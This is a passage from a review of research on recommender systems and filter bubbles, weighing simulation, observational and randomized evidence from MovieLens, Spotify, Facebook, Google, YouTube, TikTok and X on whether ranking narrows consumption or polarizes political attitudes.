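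In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how easily users could escape a filter bubble by trying. They used a language model to simulate 200 users, first instructed to explore beyond their tastes and then to rely on the recommender. Under every system, the users told to explore received recommendations from more categories. In one comparison, changing the user's behaviour made more difference than changing the algorithm, which supports the view that narrowing depends on both.

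To measure how easily users can leave a bubble, Feng and colleagues divide the number of categories offered to explorers by the number offered to the reliant users. More accurate recommenders tended to score lower, so the researchers conclude that accuracy makes a bubble harder to leave. The measure is somewhat doubtful, because a recommender that picks at random scored 1.35, higher than an accurate system's 1.24. Its score should be about 1, since it ignores what users do. The explorers were also told to be more active, so they may have been offered more categories just because they looked through more pages.

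The study is more convincing about small amounts of randomness, which again did not help. Replacing 30% of a recommendation list with random items slightly lowered the score, which returned to its starting level only when about 70% of the list was random.

Generative recommenders, such as the version of Gemini that produces codes for YouTube videos, could behave differently from systems that score each item separately. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative systems with two conventional ones. ("Information cocoon" means much the same as "filter bubble".) A language model simulated 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated buyer picked one of five recommended items, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the picks.

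The range of categories offered to each buyer shrank in most cases, and early on it shrank fastest under the conventional systems. Different buyers' lists also came to share more items. For office products, the average overlap between two buyers' lists ended at 0.22 and 0.14 under the conventional systems, and at 0.11 and 0.06 under the generative ones. In one set of toy categories, however, the generative system OneRec offered a wider range than it had in the first cycle, and this lasted to the end.

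The generative systems narrowed less visibly, because buyers could still see many different items, but those items came from fewer broad regions of the catalogue. These systems write each item's code one piece at a time, and the first piece selects the region. In TIGER, the other generative system, the ten most common first pieces accounted for 27% of the office-product recommendations at the start and 87% by the end. TIGER narrowed more when the researchers built the codes from buying patterns instead of product descriptions, although the reverse was sometimes true for toys. The same question arises for YouTube, whose codes rely partly on which videos people watch together, but results for office products are weak evidence about videos.

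Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and warn that their effect sizes are not estimates of how severe the problem is in reality. The same caution applies to every simulation here, because the researchers have to decide in advance how users behave. In Chaney's simulation, users have fixed tastes and are strongly drawn to the top of a list. In Barlacchi's, shoppers return to old favourites. In Yang's, buyers have to choose one of the five items offered and cannot search for something else or leave.

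In Jiang's model, such a decision can reverse the result. Suppose that a click leaves the user slightly tired of an item, as people tire of a song they have played many times, and that seeing the item without clicking lets her appetite for it recover. The step then has the opposite sign, and the same equations pull her interest back towards zero instead of out to an extreme. A simulation can establish that one kind of user would narrow under one kind of recommender, but not how many real people are like that user.

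### Films on MovieLens

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen et al., 2014) looked for narrowing over time in the ratings of real users of MovieLens, a research website that recommends films by collaborative filtering. The researchers left out each person's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn the person's tastes. They also left out ratings from the next three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before they joined. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used detailed descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

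The study compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never took any. As people rated more films, the films MovieLens recommended to them became more alike, and so did the films they watched, judging by their ratings. Pariser would have predicted this, but the people who followed recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them. Tien Nguyen's summary of the work suggests that narrowing is a natural part of developing a taste, and that recommendations can slow it.

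The comparison is useful because it includes people whose choices narrowed even though they didn't follow recommendations. Researchers who studied only followers would have seen a steady narrowing and might easily have attributed all of it to the recommender. But nobody assigned people to the two groups. People who follow film recommendations may be more adventurous to begin with, or may use the site for a different purpose, and either could explain why their choices narrowed less.

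Aridor and colleagues built the model in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* to explain the MovieLens result. In the model, too, people settle into similar items without recommendations. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) are less optimistic about how much recommendations help. In their simulation, recommendations based on past consumption drew everyone towards the same blockbusters but had no significant effect on the range of any one person's consumption.

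### Podcasts on Spotify

A randomized experiment avoids comparing people who chose to follow recommendations with people who didn't. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed one that Spotify ran for two weeks in April and May 2019. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw ten suggestions in a row labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For about 405,000 people, a model chose the ten using their music listening and demographic details. The other 448,000 or so got the ten podcasts most popular among users of their age group, gender and country.

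Holtz and colleagues found that personalization raised the number of podcasts played per person on Spotify by 29%. They also gave each person a diversity score based on the platform's 13 podcast categories.

The effect of personalization on this score depends on which people are included. Across everyone in the experiment, average diversity was 21% higher with personalized suggestions. But someone who plays no podcasts scores zero, as does someone who plays only true crime, and personalization turned more non-listeners into listeners. Among people who played at least one podcast, diversity was 11.5% lower with personalization, but this comparison is also flawed because the extra listeners may have differed from the rest. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either set of suggestions, and found a fall of 11.3%.

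This is the best evidence here that personalization can narrow what one person consumes. Holtz and colleagues also found that people's listening became about 6% more different from one another's on their measure, so both changes went in the direction Pariser feared. However, part of the fall in individual diversity scores could come from the category labels. Podcast makers choose their own labels, and a play of a show with four labels counts as a quarter of a play in each category. If personalization led people to shows with fewer labels, their scores would drop even if they wouldn't consider their listening any narrower.

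The fall was largest, at 18%, for podcasts that people started from the home screen, where the suggestions appeared. It was 3% for podcasts they found elsewhere in the app. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some vanished, so two weeks of personalized suggestions don't seem to have changed people's tastes for long.

The Spotify experiment measured what happens when personalized suggestions replace popular ones, but not the feedback loop that arises when the system trains on people's responses. Spotify calculated both sets of suggestions in advance and never updated them, and the row of suggestions disappeared as soon as a person played or followed a podcast.

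### A feedback loop on a live platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides good evidence of the loop. To encourage people to go to bed, a large short-video platform raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to rest. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m., and only for a randomly selected group.

The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use of the platform by 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Because these people rarely saw such videos, they produced too little data to change the recommendations. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender kept showing them related videos afterwards.

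This resembles the case of the two-topic user whose feed was stuck on B after an unlucky start. The campaign unintentionally served as exploration, revealing a taste that the ordinary feed had hidden. The experiment is strong evidence that responses to a recommendation can change later recommendations on a live platform. It is weaker evidence about narrowing, because extra celebrity videos might broaden one person's feed but crowd out other subjects in another's.

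### Why the results differ

The MovieLens and Spotify results can both be true of the same recommender, because they compare recommendations with different alternatives. On MovieLens, people who followed recommendations narrowed less than people who chose films by themselves. On Spotify, personalized suggestions led to narrower listening than a list of popular podcasts did. Someone who always watches westerns, for example, will probably see more kinds of film with a recommender than without one, and even more kinds from a list of the month's most popular films.

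The type of recommender matters too. Barlacchi and colleagues gave the same simulated shoppers different systems and compared full reliance on each with none. LightGCN more than doubled the similarity between shoppers, while NeuMF cut it by a third. Some recommenders send everyone to the bestsellers and others send each person to different items, so findings about one kind may not apply to the other.

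Researchers also measure diversity differently. Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 study by Lee and Hosanagar, which found that recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher. Lee and Hosanagar measured diversity in the products people bought, while the Spotify study measured it in categories. A reader who goes from one bestselling thriller to six obscure ones has bought a wider range of products without leaving the category. Another 2019 experiment, by Claussen and colleagues, agrees with the Spotify result. It found that personalization reduced the diversity of what individuals consumed, including in parts of the website that weren't personalized.

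Differences in time span are the hardest to allow for. In the two-topic loop, the first round moves the feed by less than five percentage points, and the narrowing builds up over repeated rounds. Spotify's experiment kept suggestions fixed for two weeks, so it could detect an immediate effect of personalization but not a gradual one. The MovieLens data cover much longer periods, but without random assignment. A direct test would randomly assign people to a recommender that keeps retraining on their choices or to one that doesn't, and measure the range of what each person consumes over many months.

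## How much ranking adds to one-sided political exposure

Political news is harder to study than podcasts because researchers have to decide which side each story is on. Many classify a story by who shares it rather than by its text, so a story that mainly conservatives share counts as conservative. They can then measure how much of a person's news comes from the other political side (cross-cutting content) before ranking, after ranking, and among the stories the person clicks on.

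### From friends' posts to clicks on Facebook

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, followed news through Facebook between July 2014 and January 2015, using records from 10.1 million American users who described their politics on their profiles. The researchers took 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and scored each by the average politics of the people who shared it. Fox News averaged +0.80, on the conservative side, and the Huffington Post −0.65, on the liberal side. Because the scores depend on who shared a link, a neutral report on farm subsidies would count as conservative if conservatives shared it.

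In a summary for the company's research site, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, give the share of hard news that was cross-cutting at each stage:

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

For both groups, the largest drop comes before any ranking, between what random users share and what friends share. This drop is much larger for liberals, whose friends shared relatively little from the other side.

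Ranking then costs each group about one percentage point. To compare that loss with the effect of clicking, Bakshy and colleagues calculated relative chances. If a liberal's friend shared a cross-cutting story, it was 8% less likely to appear in the liberal's feed than a story from the liberal side. For conservatives the figure was 5%. Once a story had appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives were 17% less likely. (A blurb that the journal Science printed with the article gives losses of 15% from ranking and 70% from clicking, which conflict with the article's own results.)

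The article concludes that individual choices limited exposure to opposing political views more than algorithms did. That holds for conservatives, but for liberals, ranking removed slightly more opposing content than their own choices about what to click, as Gateway Journalism Review's *Facebook v Science* pointed out.

The "shown in the feed" stage also partly reflects users' behaviour. Friends shared hard news 3.8 billion times in these records, but only 903 million of those posts appeared on users' screens. Some of the rest were too far down the feed to be seen, and how far users scrolled depended on their patience as well as on the ranking.

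### The sample and the employer

Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, objected to the study's sample. Only 9% of adult American users stated their politics on their profiles, and the researchers could place only 46% of those answers on a left-right scale. That leaves about 4% of users, and the study also excluded anyone who logged in on fewer than four days a week. People who state their politics on their profiles probably treat political news differently from people who don't, so the selection method is tied to the behaviour under study.

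The three researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015). They put the sample at 25% of active American adults on Facebook and said they had picked politically committed people because many worries about echo chambers concern such people. They accepted that the results don't describe the whole public. Men and frequent users were more likely to be in the sample. In a preliminary analysis, people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting content at every stage, which suggests that the typical user's feed was less one-sided than the table implies. It is still unknown how much of this content the ranking removed from the typical user's feed.

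The main claim was also reworded. Hargittai quotes the online version from May 2015, in which the researchers "conclusively establish" that choices matter more than algorithms. The version printed in June omits that phrase and limits the claim to the population they studied.

Facebook employed all three researchers and funded the work. According to the article, the company placed no restrictions on design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review. Christian Sandvig, in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), called the framing an alibi and complained that nobody without access to the platform could repeat the research. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan was more sympathetic and warned that Facebook might stop publishing if critics attacked every study. The researchers' employment seems a better reason to doubt the framing than to doubt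 the numbers, since the study found that Facebook's ranking reduced cross-cutting news for both groups.

Sandvig also argued against asking whether choice or ranking is more to blame, because they happen in sequence. He compared the study to testing whether smoking or mining is more dangerous by studying miners who smoke. People can click only on what the ranking shows them, and the same link was about 10–15% more likely to be clicked at the top of the feed than in fortieth place. Clicks also affected ranking, since Facebook ranked stories partly by which websites a user had clicked on before. If a conservative ignores liberal newspapers in July, the software may show fewer of their stories in August, and the table would then attribute that reduction to ranking.

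The friends stage has a similar problem, because Facebook suggests friends. Messing, one of the three researchers, acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the claim about choices had ignored this. The 2015 percentages are a fair account of where cross-cutting news dropped out among frequent users who disclosed their politics, but they can't be used to divide responsibility between those users and the company.

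### How far apart the two audiences are

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) analyzed Americans' web-browsing records in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*. They found that when people reached articles through social networks or search engines, they saw more material from the side they liked less, but the average liberal and the average conservative also read articles that were modestly further apart politically.

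Switching to social media can show people more news from the other side while also moving their average news diets further apart. In a hypothetical example, news is scored from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A liberal reads only a centre-left paper at −0.2 and a conservative reads only a centre-right paper at +0.2, so they are 0.4 apart and neither reads anything from the other side. Both then switch to social media, where eight of every ten articles the liberal reads score −0.6 and two score +0.6. For the conservative, these proportions are reversed. Each now gets a fifth of their news from the other side, but their averages are −0.36 and +0.36, which are 0.72 apart.

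González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, measured the separation of the two audiences with aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Their index works like this:

segregation = average conservative share of the audience for the news conservatives see − the same average for the news liberals see

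The segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same news and 1 if they see none in common. The researchers reported that segregation was high. It was lowest for the news users could have seen, higher for the news they saw after ranking, and highest for the news they engaged with. The researchers also found that the separation was uneven, with a large body of news that almost only conservatives consumed.

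Messing disputed the part about ranking in a letter to Science, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). Segregation rose after ranking when the researchers grouped stories by website, but stayed about the same when they treated each web page separately.

Measured segregation depends heavily on whether exposure is counted by website or by individual item. Suppose 90 conservatives and 10 liberals see one YouTube video, and 10 conservatives and 90 liberals see another. Segregation by website is 0, because both groups visited YouTube in equal numbers. Segregation by video is 0.64, because the average conservative saw a video with an audience that was 82% conservative, while the average liberal saw one with an audience that was 18% conservative (0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64). If ranking favoured newspapers over links to YouTube and Reddit, segregation by website would rise even if people saw as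 much partisan material as before.

In the reply printed with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer noted that ranking did increase segregation for posts by friends and by pages (the public profiles of organizations and celebrities), but greatly reduced it for posts in groups. Segregation also rose among the users most interested in politics. Ranking increased polarization, measured by how far stories clustered at the two political extremes, whether the researchers counted websites or individual web pages.

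Messing has an interest here, because he is a former Facebook employee defending a conclusion close to his own earlier one. But the reply doesn't show an overall rise in segregation at the level of single pages, which better reflects what people saw. Facebook's ranking in 2020 most likely added little to segregation overall, because opposite effects in different parts of the feed roughly cancelled out. Messing's analysis also suggests that ranking in 2020 moved both liberals and conservatives towards liberal content, so conservatives saw more cross-cutting news than their friends had shared, whereas in 2014 they had seen less.

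The news was already segregated before Facebook ranked it. In *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, Lazer told Northeastern Global News that pages and groups were responsible for much of the separation, more than friends were. Facebook also recommends pages and groups, and none of these figures measure how much those recommendations contributed to the separation.

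### Results and clicks on Google Search

Search is a useful comparison because people say what they want before the software ranks anything. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) recorded what Google showed people and what they clicked on. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers used a browser extension that saved every results page. The researchers scored news websites from −1 to 1 by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter, and gave more weight to sites near the top of the page.

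The study's preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), reports the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

| Gap in average score | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people clicked on | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in search results was about the distance between The Washington Post and The New York Times, while the gap in all browsing was about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Most of the small gap in results reflected differences in people's age, other characteristics and search terms. For example, strong Republicans saw slightly different news than independents did in 2020, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues adjusted for what people searched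 for. After the same adjustment, strong Republicans still clicked on more right-leaning results than independents did. Strong Democrats showed no such difference from independents.

These findings are good evidence against a strong political filter bubble on Google Search. The cleanest comparison is between the results people saw and the ones they clicked, because both sets of data come from the same people on the same pages. The larger gap in all browsing is harder to attribute to choice, since it includes articles that people reached through Facebook or YouTube, where other recommenders had already influenced what they saw.

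The sample was small, with results pages from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The scores also treat every article on a website alike, which could hide segregation, as Messing found Facebook's website-level figures did. Tech Policy Press's *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google Researchers Conclude* noted that results can be similar for everyone without being good. Google's pages sometimes included unreliable news sites, although less often in 2020 (0.7% of pages) than in 2018 (2.1%).

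Browsing records from Europe and the United States also suggest that people do much of the selecting themselves. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (2024) found that people's choices were more ideological for political news than for other news, especially for articles they spent longer on. Most of the news they read wasn't political.

### Bots that copy real viewers on YouTube

None of these studies shows what a particular person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to estimate this by giving several automated accounts the same viewing history and then having them choose later videos in different ways.

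1. The researchers began with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and cut out sequences of 120 YouTube videos that real people had watched.
2. They picked 125 of these sequences, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist channels and 93 from people who watched far-right ones.
3. For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos. YouTube now had the same information about all four.
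4. One bot, the control, went on to watch the remaining 60 videos that the real person had watched.
5. The other three ignored the person and followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

The researchers scored every video by the politics of its channel, and compared the control with the bots that followed recommendations:

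preference = control bot's average score − recommendation-following bot's average score

A positive difference means that the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The difference was small for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers it was positive and grew with the amount of far-right material they watched. On average, relying on recommendations led to less partisan viewing, especially for the heaviest partisans.

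A second experiment measured how long YouTube's recommendations reflect an old preference. Bots watched either 30 or 120 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right recommendations had essentially disappeared from the sidebar, regardless of how many far-right videos the bots had watched. They lasted longer on the homepage, and longer still for bots that had watched 120. Sidebar suggestions appear next to the video being watched, so it makes sense that they depend more on recent viewing.

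Hosseinmardi and colleagues contrast their results with earlier audits, in which bots or people followed fixed rules and received ideologically biased recommendations. The two sets of results can both be correct. Suppose a bot with a right-wing history gets videos that average 0.4, while a bot with a centrist history gets videos that average 0. An auditor would correctly report that YouTube recommends right-wing videos to right-wing viewers. But if the person whose history the bot copied went on to watch videos that averaged 0.7, the recommendations were more moderate than that person's own viewing. The audit measures what YouTube offers a partisan, but testing Pariser's second premise, that software narrows people's diets beyond their own choices, requires comparing those recommendations with what the person chose to watch.

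The control bot closely approximates what the person watched, but it is a less accurate guide to what they would have watched without a recommender. YouTube was showing the real viewer recommendations, and some of the 120 videos were probably among them. If years of recommendations had shifted someone to the right, this design would count the shift as the person's own preference.

Real viewers also pick differently from the bots. A list of 30 videos can be moderate on average and still include five from the far right, and a committed viewer may click on those five every time. So the moderating effect is strong evidence that YouTube did not push passive viewers towards the extremes in this period. It is weaker evidence about viewers who look for extreme videos.

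YouTube changed its recommendations substantially in 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the years after that. YouTube has since begun using a version of Gemini to find candidate videos, so the figure of 30 videos may no longer hold.

### TikTok and X during and after the 2024 election

TikTok users have less choice over what they see, because the "For You" feed plays one recommended video after another and they influence it mainly through how they respond. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, audited the feed with new accounts every week from April to November 2024. Each account had a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia. Accounts watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party on the first day, then watched whatever TikTok recommended for the next six days. Some Georgia accounts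 skipped the first day to provide a neutral comparison. Language models labelled the videos from their transcripts.

Republican and Democratic accounts both received more videos from their own side than the neutral accounts did, so one day of partisan viewing made a feed more one-sided. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

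Most of that extra cross-cutting material attacked the Democrats. Attacks on their own party made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts. Videos praising the opposing party were rare for both (2.9% and 2.3%). Counting cross-cutting videos without separating attacks from praise would make the Democratic accounts' feeds look more diverse.

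Partisan accounts also received more content from their own side as the election approached. Each account lasted only a week, so a feedback loop within a single account can't explain this increase. Within that week, the amount of political content jumped after the first day and then declined, though it stayed well above the neutral level. The trend over the months must have come from something outside the accounts, such as other users' behaviour, the supply of videos or a change by TikTok.

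The cause of the Republican skew is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), called it a bias in the algorithm. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 simple models in which public metrics such as likes, comments and followers determined what TikTok recommended, and none produced a skew as large as the real one. They also calculated that, to explain the skew, a hidden measure of engagement would have to differ between the parties' videos by 98 times as much as likes did. This doesn't rule out such a measure, because 98 times a small gap may not be large, and TikTok has data that outsiders don't, such as how long people watch. In the 2026 version, they write that the data can't determine the mechanism.

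A later audit supports this caution. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and a co-author, 2026) investigated whether TikTok was secretly hiding some political posts. In the videos collected, a more engaged audience explained the differences in visibility better than suppression did.

A skew towards one party is also different from a filter bubble. If software moves everyone's feed to the right, Republicans see less from the other side and Democrats see more. The direction of the skew isn't the same everywhere. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites the same researchers' 2023 audit of YouTube, which found a skew to the left.

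*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reviews several audits of X, formerly Twitter. In 2021 Bandy and Diakopoulos used bots that imitated members of different communities, and found that Twitter's algorithmic feed showed the bots more niche partisan accounts and fewer sources with readers in both parties. A 2025 audit found that the algorithmic feed had a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. The 2021 result supports Pariser better than anything in the Google study does, although X has since rebuilt the feed.

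### What test accounts can and cannot show

Researchers can use automated test accounts, often called sock puppets, to control what a simulated user watches. If two new accounts differ only in the videos they watched on the first day, any consistent difference in their later recommendations must come from how the platform responded to those videos. Researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times without the company's permission or data. This makes test accounts well suited to studying how a platform responds to different viewing habits, such as whether it treats Democratic and Republican viewing in the same way.

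These audits are much weaker evidence of how many people get such treatment. Few users begin their time on TikTok with 400 videos for one party. Hosseinmardi and colleagues criticize some audits for assuming viewing far more extreme than any real user's. Only 1.12% of the histories they studied fell into the far-right group, against about 66% in the centrist one. A result for a far-right bot may therefore be accurate but apply to very few viewers.

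Bots also don't react as people do. They have no friends to share things with them, don't get bored, and never close the app because an ad annoyed them. If a bot watches everything, the platform keeps recording interest. In the two-topic feed described earlier, a small difference between the user's click rates determined how the feed narrowed. A test account has only the click rates programmed into it, and it has no beliefs that a recommendation could change.

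Attempts to train audit accounts can also fail. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that having accounts passively watch many partisan election videos did not produce meaningful political personalization. The study needed a more deliberate training phase, followed by a check that each account's recommendations reflected the intended leaning. In 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues had produced clear differences with up to 400 videos. The amount of viewing or a change in TikTok might explain the discrepancy. Either way, when an audit finds no personalization, the reason may only be that the training failed.

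TikTok's recommendations are hard to check because the app plays each video as it loads, so looking at the recommendations can change them. The comment-section researchers avoided this by collecting the recommended videos without registering a view. Platforms also try to shut down bots. Ibrahim and colleagues started 567 runs on TikTok but could use only 323, partly because of bot detection, and stricter detection ended their data collection just after the election.

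Audits with real users solve some of these problems, but their samples are small and self-selected. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) used data that volunteers shared from their own feeds. For 51 far-left participants, the algorithm amplified posts from far-left friends by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). It appeared to reduce posts from right-leaning friends by 11.2%, but the interval ran from a 32.8% reduction to a 12.4% increase. This is reasonable evidence that Twitter amplified friends who agreed with the volunteers, but it doesn't establish whether Twitter reduced posts from friends who disagreed with them.

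## Whether changing the feed changes political attitudes

Partisans often have one-sided feeds. The feeds may have made them partisan, or partisans may have chosen feeds that suited their existing views. Researchers have tested Pariser's third premise, that narrower exposure changes what people believe, by changing the feeds of randomly chosen people and then asking them about politics.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, usually with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how far answers typically lie from the average. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would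 move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past about five others.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to run experiments with outside academics. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over the text of the papers. Two of the experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the vote and the dispute over its result.

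Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the effect of one-sided feeds directly, after first measuring how one-sided ordinary feeds were. The median American Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources.

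The experiment covered 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded sources, whether or not it was about politics. This changed the average feed considerably:

| Source of the posts seen | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

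Surveys after the election covered eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims about the election. None changed measurably, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. They also estimated effects within particular groups, such as strong conservatives or people who knew little about politics, and none of those 272 estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

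This is strong evidence that a moderately less one-sided Facebook feed did not quickly change people's politics. But the change in the political content people saw was smaller than it appears in the table. People with the usual feed saw about 143 like-minded posts a day, and people with the changed feed saw 92. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed. If the same share of the removed posts was political, the experiment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. Participants could also still get political information from television, friends and the rest of the internet.

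Participants also resisted the change a little. They were more likely than the comparison group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to each cross-cutting post.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users over the same three months. Each platform had more than 20,000 participants. Participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth.

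According to the NYU summary, the chronological feed increased political posts on Facebook by 15.2% and posts from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while reducing uncivil posts by 43%. People also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On Instagram, the feed increased political posts by 4.8% and posts from untrustworthy sources by 22.1%, but did not reduce incivility. It did not significantly change affective polarization, disagreement over issues or political knowledge on either platform.

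This null result is harder to interpret than Nyhan's, because the chronological feed changed several things that might work against each other. Less incivility could calm people, while more untrustworthy political content could anger them. The average effect would be near zero if neither change mattered, or if both did and they cancelled out. In Nyhan's experiment, the side effects would all be expected to push attitudes in the same direction. People saw fewer like-minded posts, and they also saw less uncivil content (down from 3.15% to 2.81% of what they saw) and less from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation (down from 0.76% to 0.55%).

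In a third experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Political news fell by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%. Polarization didn't change, but participants knew less about the news, because reshares had also brought them a lot of reliable reporting.

Three months may be too short for attitudes to change, and Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* adds that the algorithm still affected the chronological group indirectly, because their friends' ranked feeds influenced what those friends shared. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) raise the related problem that if ranking gives angry posts a larger audience, politicians and campaigners have a reason to write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will read those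 posts too. The Meta experiment compares two groups who share the same supply of posts, so it can't detect any effect of ranking on that supply.

Nyhan and colleagues also point out that they only reduced like-minded content and, for ethical reasons, chose not to increase it. An increase might polarize people more than a decrease depolarizes them. The experiment could not undo the effects of previous years on Facebook, although people who had joined more recently responded no differently.

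### Meta's emergency changes to the ranking

While these experiments were running, Meta changed the algorithm by introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures in their article, and Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that the omission could mislead readers. The measures changed the algorithmic feed, which Guess and colleagues used as the comparison for the chronological feed.

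Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset to count views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 until early March 2021 than at other times. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (the same result as the 68.8% increase in the chronological feed). Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that difference.

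By a rough calculation, ordinary ranking without the measures would have cut untrustworthy content by 22% rather than 41%. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, the algorithmic feed in the experiment contained 59. If the measures removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts it would otherwise have shown, it would have contained about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The true figure is probably between 22% and 41%, because the measures covered only a little over half of the experiment's days. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, with Bagchi and colleagues using ratings of news outlets and Guess and colleagues counting posts from any source with at least two reports against it.

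Guess and colleagues partly answered this criticism in the original article, where they wrote that their results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat but consider it too weak, because the ranking changed partway through the experiment. They also worry that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it and change it back afterwards. They don't accuse Meta of doing this, but Meta did later withdraw the measures.

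The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. The emergency measures made the two feeds differ more in untrustworthy content, and people's attitudes still did not diverge. However, the measures may have made the algorithmic feed unusually mild, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence of how Facebook's ranking affects attitudes in a normal month. The criticism applies less to Nyhan's comparison, since both of his groups had algorithmic feeds and Meta's measures presumably affected them alike.

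### A news recommender and a copy of YouTube

Researchers who build their own platform avoid the risk of a company changing it. In *Divided by the Algorithm?*, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) had 750 people use a working news recommender that suggested articles similar in content to those they had read. Some versions also favoured negative articles or a balance of positive and negative ones. Overall, they found only limited evidence that the recommender polarized participants.

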